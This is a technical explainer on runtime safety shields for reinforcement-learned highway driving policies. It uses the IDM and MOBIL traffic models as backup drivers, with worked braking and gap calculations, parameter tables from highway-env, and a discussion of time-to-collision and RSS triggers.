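# Runtime safety shields for learned driving policies: IDM and MOBIL as backup drivers, and their cost in speed

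## What a runtime safety shield does for a learned driving policy

A runtime safety shield is software that sits between a learned driving policy and the car's steering, throttle and brakes, and overrides the policy when its next action looks unsafe. The learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) or by imitating recorded human driving. The shield has a monitor, which checks each action the policy proposes, and a simpler backup controller, which takes over when the check fails. On highways, the backup often combines two rules from traffic research: the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets speed and following distance, and MOBIL, which decides on lane changes.

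In an invented example, a car under a learned policy is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) in the middle lane of a three-lane highway, 30 metres behind a truck travelling at 22 metres per second. The policy proposes a move into the left lane, where another car is 15 metres behind and travelling at 35 metres per second. That gap shrinks by 10 metres every second and would close in 1.5 seconds, less time than most lane changes take. The monitor rejects the lane change, and the backup keeps the car in its lane and brakes gently until it matches the truck's speed.

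Traffic researchers call the car under control the ego vehicle, the truck ahead its leader, and the car coming up behind in the left lane a follower. The gap is the distance between one vehicle's front bumper and the next one's rear bumper. In the IDM literature, time headway is the gap to the leader divided by the ego vehicle's speed. Here it is 30/25, or 1.2 seconds.

### One control step

The shield repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors and perception software deliver an observation: the ego vehicle's speed and lane, and the positions and speeds of its neighbours. The policy turns the observation into a proposed action, either a steering and acceleration command or a discrete choice such as "change left". The monitor then checks the proposal. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review a family of shields in which the check is a short simulation.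 The monitor predicts what happens if the policy drives for one more interval and the backup drives from then on. The proposal passes if the predicted car stays out of unsafe states the whole way and ends in a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. In symbols, with x for the current state and Δt for the interval:

- action sent to the car = policy(x), if the path "policy for Δt, then backup" is safe
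- action sent to the car = backup(x), otherwise

In the review's highway example, Δt is 0.05 seconds and the backup's stretch is 3 seconds. A shield's trigger is the condition under which it overrules the policy. The trigger is usually predicted danger, though some shields use the policy's uncertainty instead.

How soon this check rejects the lane change above depends on what counts as one action. If "change left" commits the car to the whole manoeuvre, the predicted path runs into the follower and the check rejects the proposal immediately. If an action is 0.05 seconds of steering, the car barely moves sideways during it, and a backup that can steer back still has room to do so. The check therefore keeps passing until the car nears the lane marking.

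### Why the policy alone gives no guarantee

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it can favour an action that is disastrous in rare cases. Suppose that squeezing into a tight gap earns 1 unit of reward for the time it saves, but once in 10,000 attempts it causes a crash with a reward of minus 1,000. The expected loss from crashes is only 0.1 per attempt, so the policy with the highest average reward squeezes in every time. A larger penalty can change this, but only if such crashes happen often enough in training for the agent to learn from them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that even an agent that has stopped experimenting and picks the best action it knows may pick an unsafe one.

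A policy can also fail because its training differed from real traffic. In the scene above, a follower that brakes instantly needs about 3.3 m/s² to avoid the ego vehicle, which is firm but ordinary braking. A policy trained in a simulation where every neighbour reacts instantly will learn that this lane change works. But a follower that takes one second to react has only 5 metres left and must brake at 10 m/s², roughly the limit of tyres on dry tarmac. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of mismatch between training and use, known as distribution shift, as a common cause of neural-network failure. Policies trained by imitation have a similar problem because recordings of good drivers contain few near-crashes, so the policy has little to copy once a small error of its own has led to one.

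### Why a simpler controller is easier to check

IDM computes acceleration from the car's speed, its gap to the car ahead, and the speed difference between the two. An engineer can test the formula over the full range of all three inputs, or prove its properties on paper. Neither is feasible for a network that takes camera images as input.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Lui Sha, 2008) uses a sorting example to explain how a system can use a component that nobody can verify. In the example, programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program only rearrange the list, check in a single pass that the result is in order, and run the slow program if the result is late or wrong. The system then always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is. Driving is harder, because no quick test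 establishes that a steering command is the right one. Sha instead accepts a command of unknown quality as long as a simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. The Boeing 777 is his practical example. It has an elaborate normal flight controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

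A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the world. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the system out of every state that its model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Current designs still face this problem. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places a guard behind a frozen driving network and feeds it the network's output and a few of its intermediate signals. This avoids the need for a second perception system, but the guard will presumably miss any car that the network misses.

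### From Simplex to shielding

Sha's arrangement of a complex controller, a simple one and a switch between them is called the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and defence systems to be able to replace control software while it was running. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and they invited the audience to put bugs into the control program. New software could improve control but could not make it worse than it was under the old software. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, brought the idea into control engineering proper and applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Only later did neural networks take the place of the untrusted upgrade.

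Shielding for reinforcement learning came from formal verification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. They treated the problem as a game against the environment and found the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those states.

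One of their examples of such planning ahead is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet full. A shield for a car must plan ahead in the same way because the car needs distance to brake.

Alshiekh and colleagues used a driving example much simpler than a highway, in which a car circled a block on a 480-by-480-pixel map with walls and no traffic. The unshielded car's rewards rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. Part of the difference may come from exploration rather than from what the policy had learned, because the learning algorithm was still choosing some actions at random. A shield built on IDM and MOBIL uses the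 same loop but usually lacks the exhaustive game-solving behind their proof.

### Before or after the policy chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues described two places for the shield. A pre-shield, which they called "preemptive", removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses from the rest. If changing left on the highway were unsafe, the shield would remove that option, and the policy might choose to slow down or hold its speed. A post-shield ("post-posed") lets the policy choose freely and corrects the choice only if it is unsafe.

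Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the policy, which is useful when the policy is good at everything except the blocked action. However, the policy must be able to take a list of forbidden actions as input. Könighofer and colleagues note that several standard learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list, and that pre-shielding can be hard to apply without one. Post-shielding has no such requirement, so it works on a finished policy that has no information about the shield, which is the usual situation when someone adds a backup driver to an existing network.

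If a learner trained with a post-shield gets the ordinary reward whenever the shield corrects an unsafe action, it has no reason to stop proposing such actions, and they can become part of its best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues accepted this, on condition that the shield stays on after training. Penalizing the learner for corrected actions reduces the problem, but they found no guarantee that this eliminates it. Anyone who switches off such a shield to measure its effect is therefore testing a policy that may have learned to rely on it.

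A post-shield also needs an action to put in place of the one it rejects. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) distinguishes projection, which picks the safe action closest to the rejected one, from replacement, which substitutes some other safe action, commonly a fallback controller's. The 2026 guard for driving networks uses projection. IDM and MOBIL are used for replacement, because their output does not depend on the action the policy proposed.

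### One action or a spell of driving

The shield can replace a single action and return control to the policy at the next step, or it can hand the car to the backup for a while. With single-step replacement, the two controllers may alternate many times a second. On the highway, a twentieth of a second after the shield rejects a lane change, the follower is only half a metre closer to the ego vehicle, so the policy receives almost the same input and will probably propose the same lane change again. Jin and colleagues warn that shields that wait until the last safe moment can oscillate at the edge of the safe region or leave a robot stuck and unable to finish its task.

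A longer handover avoids the flicker but needs a rule for returning control to the policy. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the simple controller in traditional Simplex kept control forever once it took over. That is tolerable for a faulty software upgrade, which somebody can repair later, but a driving policy that is permanently replaced after one bad lane change is of little use. Phan and colleagues added a way to return control to the policy. Nesti and colleagues treat the return as a normal part of the design and suggest hysteresis, meaning a stricter condition for giving control back than for taking it away.

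*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) softens the switch by mixing the two commands:

- command = W₁ × policy's command + W₂ × backup's command

Classical Simplex switches directly from W₁ = 1, W₂ = 0 to W₁ = 0, W₂ = 1, while the weighted version can pass through values in between. Intermediate values seem sensible for braking but doubtful for lane changes, because a car halfway between "change left" and "stay" would straddle the line.

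These choices affect the intervention count. If an activation is one unbroken period in which the shield replaces the policy's actions, a shield that switches on and off rapidly can produce dozens of activations on a stretch of road where a steadier shield produces one long activation. An activation rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of control steps, a share of time, or a number per kilometre.

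### The simulators

Much of the research on highway shields is done in simulation, often with one of two open-source programs. highway-env, a Python package by Edouard Leurent, simulates short stretches of multi-lane road. The policy typically picks one of five actions (change left, change right, go faster, go slower, or keep the same lane and speed), and the surrounding cars drive by IDM and MOBIL by default. A backup that uses the same two rules therefore drives among cars that behave much as it does, which is easier than driving in real traffic. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), from the German Aerospace Center, simulates whole road networks and lets an outside program control individual vehicles. Its default settings cap the commanded speed at what SUMO's own driver model considers safe, so a policy tested with those settings already has a kind of shield.

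### Acting early costs speed

The designer of a shield has to decide how much danger should trigger it. In the highway scene, suppose the monitor accepts a lane change only if the follower, after a one-second reaction time, can avoid hitting the ego vehicle by braking no harder than some limit. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a limit of 8 m/s² requires a gap of about 16 metres, a limit of 4 requires 22.5 metres, and a limit of 2 requires 35. The most cautious setting prevents more crashes because it leaves room for a follower who is looking at a phone. It also rejects many gaps that would have been safe, and each time the ego vehicle stays behind the truck at 22 m/s when it could be doing 25.

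Könighofer and colleagues show the same trade-off in a grid world where a simulated drone delivers packages in gusty wind. They set the permitted risk of a crash within 20 steps at 0, 3 or 5 per cent. Stricter shields had fewer violations, but the strictest sent the drone the long way round a building and earned a lower final reward. The two looser shields improved both reward and safety compared with no shield, because they kept the learner from wasting time on hopeless routes. This benefit arises during training, so a shield added to an already trained driving policy cannot be relied on to provide it.

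Some of a shield's interventions are avoidable. Kim and colleagues simulated a five-lane road on which the ego vehicle's own lane was clear, a moving obstacle occupied the next lane, and the backup manoeuvre was a change to an empty lane beyond it. The main controller was a conventional planner, not a learned policy, and there were only five trials. A shield with the one-interval check described above left the planner in control 67.5 per cent of the time. Backup CBF, which adjusts the planner's commands to keep the backup manoeuvre available, left its commands unchanged 60.8 per cent of the time. Both intervened because the backup manoeuvre was about to become unavailable, although the vehicle did not need it. A third method, gatekeeper, looks for any moment in the next six seconds at which a switch to the backup would still work, and it never intervened. However, it relies on a longer forecast,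 so its result holds only if the other cars do what the model predicts over those seconds.

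## Building the backup driver from IDM and MOBIL

Besides IDM and MOBIL, a backup driver needs a small, routine steering controller to keep the car on the centre line of its lane. How well the backup performs depends mostly on IDM and MOBIL, two rules originally developed to simulate traffic.

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced IDM to reproduce jams measured on German freeways. They modelled a single lane and left lane changes out. IDM gives a car's acceleration as

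- acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where the desired gap s* is

- s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

v is the car's speed, s is its gap to the leader, and Δv is its speed minus the leader's, which is positive when the car is closing in. The builder chooses six parameters: the desired speed v₀, the desired time gap T, the standstill gap s₀, the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable deceleration b, and the exponent δ, usually 4.

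### The equation term by term

Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for full acceleration, and the other two terms subtract from it. The term (v/v₀)^δ rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at the desired speed, so acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. With δ = 4, most of the fall comes at higher speeds, and at half the desired speed the car still has 94 per cent of its full acceleration. The last term is the squared ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap, s. On an empty road s is very large and the term is close to 0. When the actual gap is half the desired gap, the term equals 4 and the car brakes hard.

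The desired gap adds up a standstill distance, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and a part that grows with closing speed. (The 2000 paper has one more part, which its authors set to zero.)

Suppose a backup takes over at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind a leader travelling at 25 m/s. The backup's settings are v₀ = 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and δ = 4.

- s* = 2 + 30 × 1.5 + (30 × 5)/(2√2) = 2 + 45 + 53 = 100 m
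- (v/v₀)⁴ = 0.66
- (s*/s)² = (100/40)² = 6.25
- acceleration = 1 × (1 − 0.66 − 6.25) = −5.9 m/s²

This is almost three times the "comfortable" 2 m/s², so b is a target, not a limit. It is also far more than needed if the leader keeps its speed, since steady braking at 5²/(2 × 40), or 0.31 m/s², would then just avoid contact. The driver behind the ego vehicle has to cope with the extra braking.

The strong reaction is easiest to explain with a stationary obstacle. A car at speed v needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2s) to stop within the gap s. Treiber and colleagues call this the kinematic deceleration, and show that the closing-speed part of IDM brakes at the square of the kinematic deceleration divided by b. At 30 m/s and 300 metres from a stationary queue, the kinematic deceleration is 1.5 m/s², and this part of IDM brakes at 1.1 m/s². At 150 metres the figures are 3 and 4.5. At 75 metres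 they are 6 and 18, and no ordinary car can brake at 18 m/s². IDM therefore brakes more gently than required while there is time to spare and harder than required when time is short. In both cases, the required deceleration moves back towards b.

### The gap IDM settles at

A car following at constant speed has zero acceleration and zero closing speed. Putting both into the equation leaves 1 − (v/v₀)^δ = ((s₀ + vT)/s)², and solving for s gives the steady gap:

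- s = (s₀ + vT)/√(1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

At 30 m/s the numerator is 47 metres, the gap that T = 1.5 s suggests. The square root in the denominator is 0.58, so the actual steady gap is about 80 metres, or 2.7 seconds. At 25 m/s the steady gap is 48 metres, and at 33 m/s it is more than 270. Close to the desired speed the car has almost no acceleration left, so even a distant leader makes it brake. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a chapter of Treiber and Kesting's textbook, lists this among IDM's flaws because T is no longer the time gap the car actually keeps.

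The surplus slows the car. If the backup takes control 47 metres behind a leader at 30 m/s, it brakes at 0.66 m/s² and drops back another 33 metres before settling, which delays the car by about a second. In dense traffic the slowdown is permanent. A lane of identical IDM cars with 50-metre gaps settles at about 25.6 m/s, whereas the time gap alone would allow 32 m/s.

An 80-metre gap also makes it easy for other drivers to cut in. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of it at 30 m/s, the backup driver is left with a gap of 37.5 metres, brakes at 1.2 m/s² and falls back until the gap is 80 metres again. This puts it 42.5 metres, or 1.4 seconds, behind where it would have been. One such cut-in per kilometre would lower its average speed by about 4 per cent, even though every car around it is travelling at 30 m/s.

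Treiber and Kesting remove the surplus in their Improved IDM, which needs no new parameters. Writing z for s*/s and a_free for a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ], they use, for speeds below v₀:

- acceleration = a(1 − z²) when the gap is shorter than desired (z ≥ 1)
- acceleration = a_free × (1 − z^(2a/a_free)) when it is longer (z < 1)

Both lines equal zero at z = 1, so the steady gap is exactly s₀ + vT, or 47 metres in the example. This change does little to reduce braking in sudden encounters. In the first example, where the gap was 40 metres and the leader was 5 m/s slower, the Improved IDM still brakes at 5.3 m/s².

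### Choosing a lane with MOBIL

Arne Kesting, Martin Treiber and Dirk Helbing published MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes") in 2007. The rule runs the car-following model, here IDM, on the present arrangement of cars and again on the arrangement after the lane change, then compares the accelerations. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) explains that the rule therefore needs no separate theory of gaps.

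MOBIL has a safety test and an incentive test, and a lane change must pass both. The safety test concerns the new follower, the car that would be directly behind the ego vehicle in the target lane:

- new follower's acceleration after the change ≥ −b_safe

The incentive test weighs the ego vehicle's gain against the effect on its neighbours. A gain is the acceleration after the change minus the acceleration before it, and the old follower is the car behind the ego vehicle in its present lane:

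- ego's gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

The politeness factor p sets how much weight the driver gives to a lane change's effect on neighbouring vehicles. At p = 0 it counts only its own gain or loss, although the safety test still applies. At p = 1 a neighbour's loss counts as much as an equal loss to the driver.

In an invented example with the settings used above, the ego vehicle follows a truck at IDM's steady gap of 39 metres, both travelling at 22 m/s, so its acceleration is zero. The left lane is empty ahead, and IDM would accelerate there at 0.81 m/s². A car in that lane, 60 metres behind the ego vehicle, is travelling at 25 m/s and accelerating at 0.68 m/s². After the lane change, that car would brake at 0.53 m/s², a drop in acceleration of 1.21 m/s². No vehicle is following the ego vehicle in its present lane.

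- Safety test with b_safe = 4: −0.53 is above −4, so the change passes.
- Incentive at p = 0.2: 0.81 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.57, above the threshold of 0.2, so the ego vehicle changes lane.
- Incentive at p = 1: 0.81 − 1.21 = −0.40, below the threshold, so it stays behind the truck.

The answer flips at a politeness of about 0.5. For a backup, a high p means fewer manoeuvres and more time behind slow vehicles.

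Because the safety test uses IDM, it is strict when the follower is faster than the ego vehicle and lax when the follower is slower. The fast follower in the opening highway scene, at 35 m/s behind a car at 25, needed 22.5 metres under a 4 m/s² braking limit. MOBIL with b_safe = 4 requires about 85 metres (with the follower's desired speed set to 40 m/s), because an IDM follower brakes harder than the closing speed requires. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the follower at 25, MOBIL accepts a gap of less than one metre, because the ego vehicle is pulling away. That leaves no room if the ego vehicle has to brake just after changing lanes, so a builder should add a minimum distance.

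MOBIL also does not limit the ego vehicle's own braking. It tests whether the new lane is better than the old one, so in an emergency it can accept a lane that requires braking at 7 m/s² because the old lane requires 9 m/s². A separate limit on the ego vehicle's deceleration in the new lane prevents this. The rule also treats a lane change as instantaneous, whereas a real one takes seconds.

MOBIL also describes human lane changes poorly. *NOVA* (2026) reports that it predicted lane-change decisions in NGSIM, a set of recorded vehicle tracks from US roads, with a balanced accuracy of 37.6 per cent, where guessing among the three possible answers would score 33.3 per cent. A formula that *NOVA* found by automated search scored 67.4 per cent. This casts doubt on simulations that use MOBIL to model nearby human drivers, but not on using MOBIL to control the ego vehicle, because a backup driver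 need not change lanes the way people do.

### Setting the parameters

Many people building a backup driver start from highway-env, whose default values appear in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*. The table compares these defaults with typical values from the developers of IDM and MOBIL.

| Parameter | Authors' value for a car | highway-env default | Effect of a higher value |
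|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ | 33.3 m/s | the car's target speed, capped at the lane's limit | Faster on an open road; shorter steady gap at a given speed |
| Time gap T | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | More room to brake; lower speed in dense traffic and more cut-ins |
| Standstill gap s₀ | 2 m | 5 m | More room in queues; little effect at highway speed |
| Maximum acceleration a | 1.4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | Quicker recovery of lost speed; harder braking at short gaps |
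| Comfortable braking b | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | Later and harder braking behind slower cars |
| Exponent δ | 4 | 4 | Brisker approach to v₀; shorter steady gap |
| Politeness p | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | Fewer lane changes; more time behind slow vehicles |
| Gain threshold | 0.2 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | Fewer lane changes for small gains |
| Limit on follower's braking b_safe | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² | Accepts shorter gaps; more risk for the new follower |
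| Time between lane decisions | none given | 1 s | Less weaving; slower escape from a blocked lane |

The maximum acceleration a multiplies the whole bracket, so it affects braking as well as acceleration. On an empty road with v₀ = 33.3 m/s, a car with a = 1 m/s² takes about ten seconds to climb from 25 back to 30 m/s, and a car with a = 3 m/s² takes just over three. A backup with a low a therefore loses more time after every brief slowdown. A higher a also makes the car brake harder when the gap is too short. In the first worked example, highway-env's settings give −7.2 m/s² even though b is 5, and the code then clips the result to −6 because it limits both acceleration and braking to 6 m/s².

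The name of b can mislead in the other direction, because a lower value can make the driver brake harder at first. Treiber and Kesting simulate a car travelling at 54 km/h when a traffic light 60 metres ahead turns red. Stopping in time requires a deceleration of 1.9 m/s². A driver with b = 1 m/s² treats this as critical and initially brakes much harder than that, while a driver with b = 4 m/s² begins gently and brakes harder later. A low b therefore produces an anticipatory driver if the obstacle comes into view early enough.

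Lowering v₀ to make a backup cautious can cause hard braking at takeover. If the learned policy is driving at 33 m/s and the backup's desired speed is 25 m/s, plain IDM brakes at 2 m/s² on an empty road with a = 1 m/s², and at 6 m/s² with a = 3 m/s². At twice the desired speed, it would brake at 15 times a. Treiber and Kesting replace the free-road term above v₀ with −b[1 − (v₀/v)^(aδ/b)], which never brakes harder than b. With a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², braking in the 33 m/s example falls to 0.85 m/s².

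Another repair is needed when the leader is much faster than the ego vehicle. The closing-speed term is then negative and can make s* negative too, but the formula squares s*, so the car still brakes. Suppose a car doing 35 m/s pulls in 20 metres ahead of a backup doing 20 m/s. The gap is opening quickly, yet the original formula with a = 1 and b = 2 makes the backup brake at almost 13 m/s². Treiber and Kesting keep s* from falling below s₀, and the car then accelerates as it should. highway-env's code omits this guard, although its larger a and b shrink the closing-speed term by nearly two-thirds.

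The code's function for turning an existing vehicle into an IDM vehicle also copies the target lane. If the learned policy has just begun a dangerous move to the left, the backup will continue it. The backup abandons a lane change in progress only when another car is moving into the same lane a short distance ahead, not when a fast car is approaching from behind. The builder therefore has to reset the target lane to the current one at takeover. The builder can also disable lane changes, which leaves a simpler backup that only follows and brakes.

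Published IDM and MOBIL settings vary widely, so drivers built from these models can behave very differently. In *Decision-making Strategy on Highway for Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2020) list a maximum acceleration of 6 m/s² for their reference driver, which is highway-env's clipping limit and twice the value of a in its IDM formula. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) give their traffic an a of 0.5 m/s², a standstill gap of 10 metres and a politeness of 0.5. Builders can also fit the settings to data. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) inferred the parameters of their rule-based driver models from recordings of German motorway traffic.

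### Is IDM collision-free?

Treiber and colleagues called IDM collision-free in 2000, and papers on learned driving still repeat the phrase. Treiber and Kesting qualify this slightly in their textbook, describing the model as free of accidents "except for very unrealistic parameters under specific circumstances". MOBIL's safety also depends on this claim. Kesting and colleagues write that its safety test rules out crashes from lane changes as long as the car-following model is crash-free.

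*Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) proves that an IDM car that starts behind its leader always keeps some positive gap, provided that the leader never reverses and the equations continue to have a solution. The guaranteed gap can be tiny. For the first worked example, the paper's formula gives about 8 centimetres if the leader never brakes and 1 centimetre if it may brake at up to 8 m/s². These are worst-case bounds, and real gaps would usually be larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

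The proof also assumes one lane, one leader, exact measurements, an instant response and brakes of unlimited strength, none of which holds for a backup driver on a highway.

Braking strength matters most. At 30 m/s and 50 metres from a stationary queue, the closing-speed term in IDM gives a deceleration of 40 m/s², which would stop an idealised car in time. A real car that manages 8 m/s² needs 56 metres and hits the queue. The same failure can happen behind a moving car. Suppose the learned policy is following 15 metres behind another car, both at 30 m/s, when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The shield hands over at once, and the backup brakes at highway-env's limit of 6 m/s². The backup needs 75 metres to stop and the leader needs 56, so the backup needs a gap of at least 19 metres and has only 15. Changing T or s₀ doesn't help here, because IDM wasn't in control early enough to build up its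 own following distance. The trigger has to fire while the gap is still long enough for the car's real braking limit.

Cut-ins have the same effect even when the policy is not at fault. Each one introduces a new leader and a new starting gap. If a car pulls in 10 metres ahead, braking at 8 m/s² can remove a speed difference of at most 12.6 m/s before the cars collide, even if the other car holds its speed.

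At very low speed, IDM has a different problem. If a stationary IDM car has a gap smaller than s₀, the formula gives a negative acceleration and the car reverses. Albeaik and colleagues simulated a start with a gap of 1 m and s₀ = 2 m, and the follower's speed diverged towards minus infinity after about one second. They warn that lane changes and on-ramps can often produce such starting positions. Traffic simulators avoid this by clipping the values, but the proof doesn't cover the clipped model. A backup driver can simply hold the brakes when the car is already stationary.

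Perception errors directly affect IDM's output. In the worked example, IDM brakes at 5.9 m/s² when its inputs are correct. If the sensors report a gap of 50 metres when it is 40, it brakes at 3.7 m/s². If they report a closing speed of 3 m/s when it is 5, it brakes at 3.5 m/s². If they miss the leader altogether, it accelerates at 0.34 m/s².

Delay is easier to limit, at least in software. Kesting and colleagues recommend recomputing IDM every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and find it roughly stable at intervals up to half the time gap, which is 0.75 seconds here. A backup that updates only once a second, as some policies that choose between "faster" and "slower" do, exceeds that limit.

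Treiber and Kesting note that traffic models describe normal conditions, whereas accidents nearly always come from exceptional mistakes. That limit is reasonable for a traffic model, but a shield hands control to its backup when conditions are no longer normal. The "collision-free" label is therefore a reason to expect good behaviour once IDM has settled at its own following distance behind a leader, but a much weaker reason to expect it in the first seconds after a takeover.

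### The constant-acceleration refinement

IDM also brakes harder than necessary in those first seconds. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, trace this to its braking term, which allows for a leader that may brake to a standstill at any moment. People following closely assume that the car ahead will keep driving roughly as it is, and they are usually right.

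The refinement adds this more relaxed view as a second opinion. The constant-acceleration heuristic (CAH) supposes that the leader keeps its present acceleration for the next few seconds, and it finds the highest acceleration at which the ego vehicle would still avoid contact. With v_l for the leader's speed and a_l for its acceleration (counted as no higher than a):

- a_CAH = v²a_l/(v_l² − 2s·a_l), if both cars would have stopped by the time the gap closed, which is the case when v_l·Δv ≤ −2s·a_l
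- a_CAH = a_l − Δv²/(2s) otherwise, with Δv set to zero if the gap is opening

If IDM's acceleration is at least as high as a_CAH, the car follows IDM. If IDM would brake harder, the car uses a blend:

- acceleration = (1 − c)·a_IDM + c·[a_CAH + b·tanh((a_IDM − a_CAH)/b)]

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the term in square brackets never falls more than b below a_CAH. The "coolness factor" c is 0.99, and the remaining 1 per cent of plain IDM keeps the car from staying at a dangerously short gap.

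In the first worked example, the leader holds its speed, so a_CAH is −0.31 m/s² and the blend gives −2.3 m/s², compared with −5.9 m/s² from IDM. If the leader is braking at 4 m/s², a_CAH becomes −3.8 m/s² and the blend gives −5.4 m/s². The refined model therefore brakes hard only when the leader is braking. IDM gives −5.9 m/s² in both cases because the leader's acceleration is not one of its inputs.

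Kesting and colleagues simulated two cut-ins that each left a gap of 10 metres. In the mild cut-in, both cars were doing 80 km/h. Plain IDM braked at 8 m/s², the most the simulation allowed; without that limit, the formula would have given about 16. The refined model braked at only around 2 m/s², but its speed still fell to 69 km/h, almost as low as IDM's 68. In the severe cut-in, the ego vehicle was doing 110 km/h and the other car 80. Both models braked close to the limit at first, but the refined one eased off sooner. It came within 4 metres of the other car and slowed to 66 km/h, while IDM came within 5.5 metres and slowed to 64.

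The refinement prevents needless emergency stops after harmless cut-ins, which matters to passengers and to the driver behind. It recovers little speed, and it gives up some distance when the danger is real. It cannot make the brakes stronger or lengthen a gap that was too short at takeover. It also needs the leader's acceleration, which the car must estimate from changes in measured speed, and Treiber and Kesting caution that this introduces errors.

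Engineers had put versions of it into test cars by 2009, and it is still in use. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) compares it and other models with recorded driving. Martin Treiber's online traffic simulation also runs on it, according to its documentation page, *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*. The standard vehicle in highway-env uses the plain formula, so a backup copied from there unchanged will brake hard after many harmless cut-ins.

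## Triggering on predicted danger while the backup can still recover

IDM drives well once it has settled at its own following distance, so the trigger has to fire while the car still has enough road to reach that distance. The road needed depends on what the other cars do next, so every danger trigger has to predict their behavior. If the prediction is optimistic, the policy stays in control longer, which leaves the backup less room to recover.

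### Time to collision

The simplest trigger uses time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed. TTC assumes that both cars keep their current speeds. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 50 metres behind a leader at 20 m/s, has a TTC of 5 seconds.

FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a time-to-collision (TTC) shield that Duong Dinh Tran and colleagues built for the shared simulated-highway problem at ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference. They require the TTC to any other vehicle to stay at or above 2 seconds, because a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings treat that as the boundary for emergency action.

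At each decision, the learned policy ranks its actions from best to worst. A model checker, a program that searches a formal model for states that break a rule, tests the top action first. If it finds a way for that action to break the 2-second rule, it tests the next one, and the car carries out the first action that passes. To stay fast, the search looks ahead only to the next decision. The replacement is therefore one of the policy's own choices, and the car needs a separate backup driver only if every action fails. In highway-env, on one-lane and three-lane roads, FOMAAD found that the shield prevented collisions and reduced driving efficiency slightly.

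Whether 2 seconds is enough depends on the closing speed. Suppose the leader keeps its speed, and the ego vehicle starts braking after a delay. The gap shrinks by closing speed × delay before braking starts, and by closing speed²/(2 × braking) afterwards. Dividing the sum by the closing speed gives the TTC that the car needs:

- TTC needed = delay + closing speed/(2 × braking)

With a 1-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the backup needs 1.8 seconds of warning at a closing speed of 10 m/s, so the 2-second limit is just enough. Above 12 m/s, it is too short. A car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s needs 3.5 seconds, or 105 metres. A 2-second trigger fires at 60 metres, and the car hits the queue at about 23 m/s.

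TTC also gives no warning when two cars travel close together at the same speed. If one car follows 5 metres behind another and both travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, but the follower will crash if the leader brakes.

### The RSS distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, covers that case by assuming that the leader may brake hard at any moment. It requires a gap of

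- d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2β) − v_l²/(2β_l), or zero if this is negative

Here v is the follower's speed, ρ is its response time, a is its maximum acceleration before it responds, and β is the braking deceleration it then applies. The leader's speed is v_l, and its maximum braking deceleration is β_l. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

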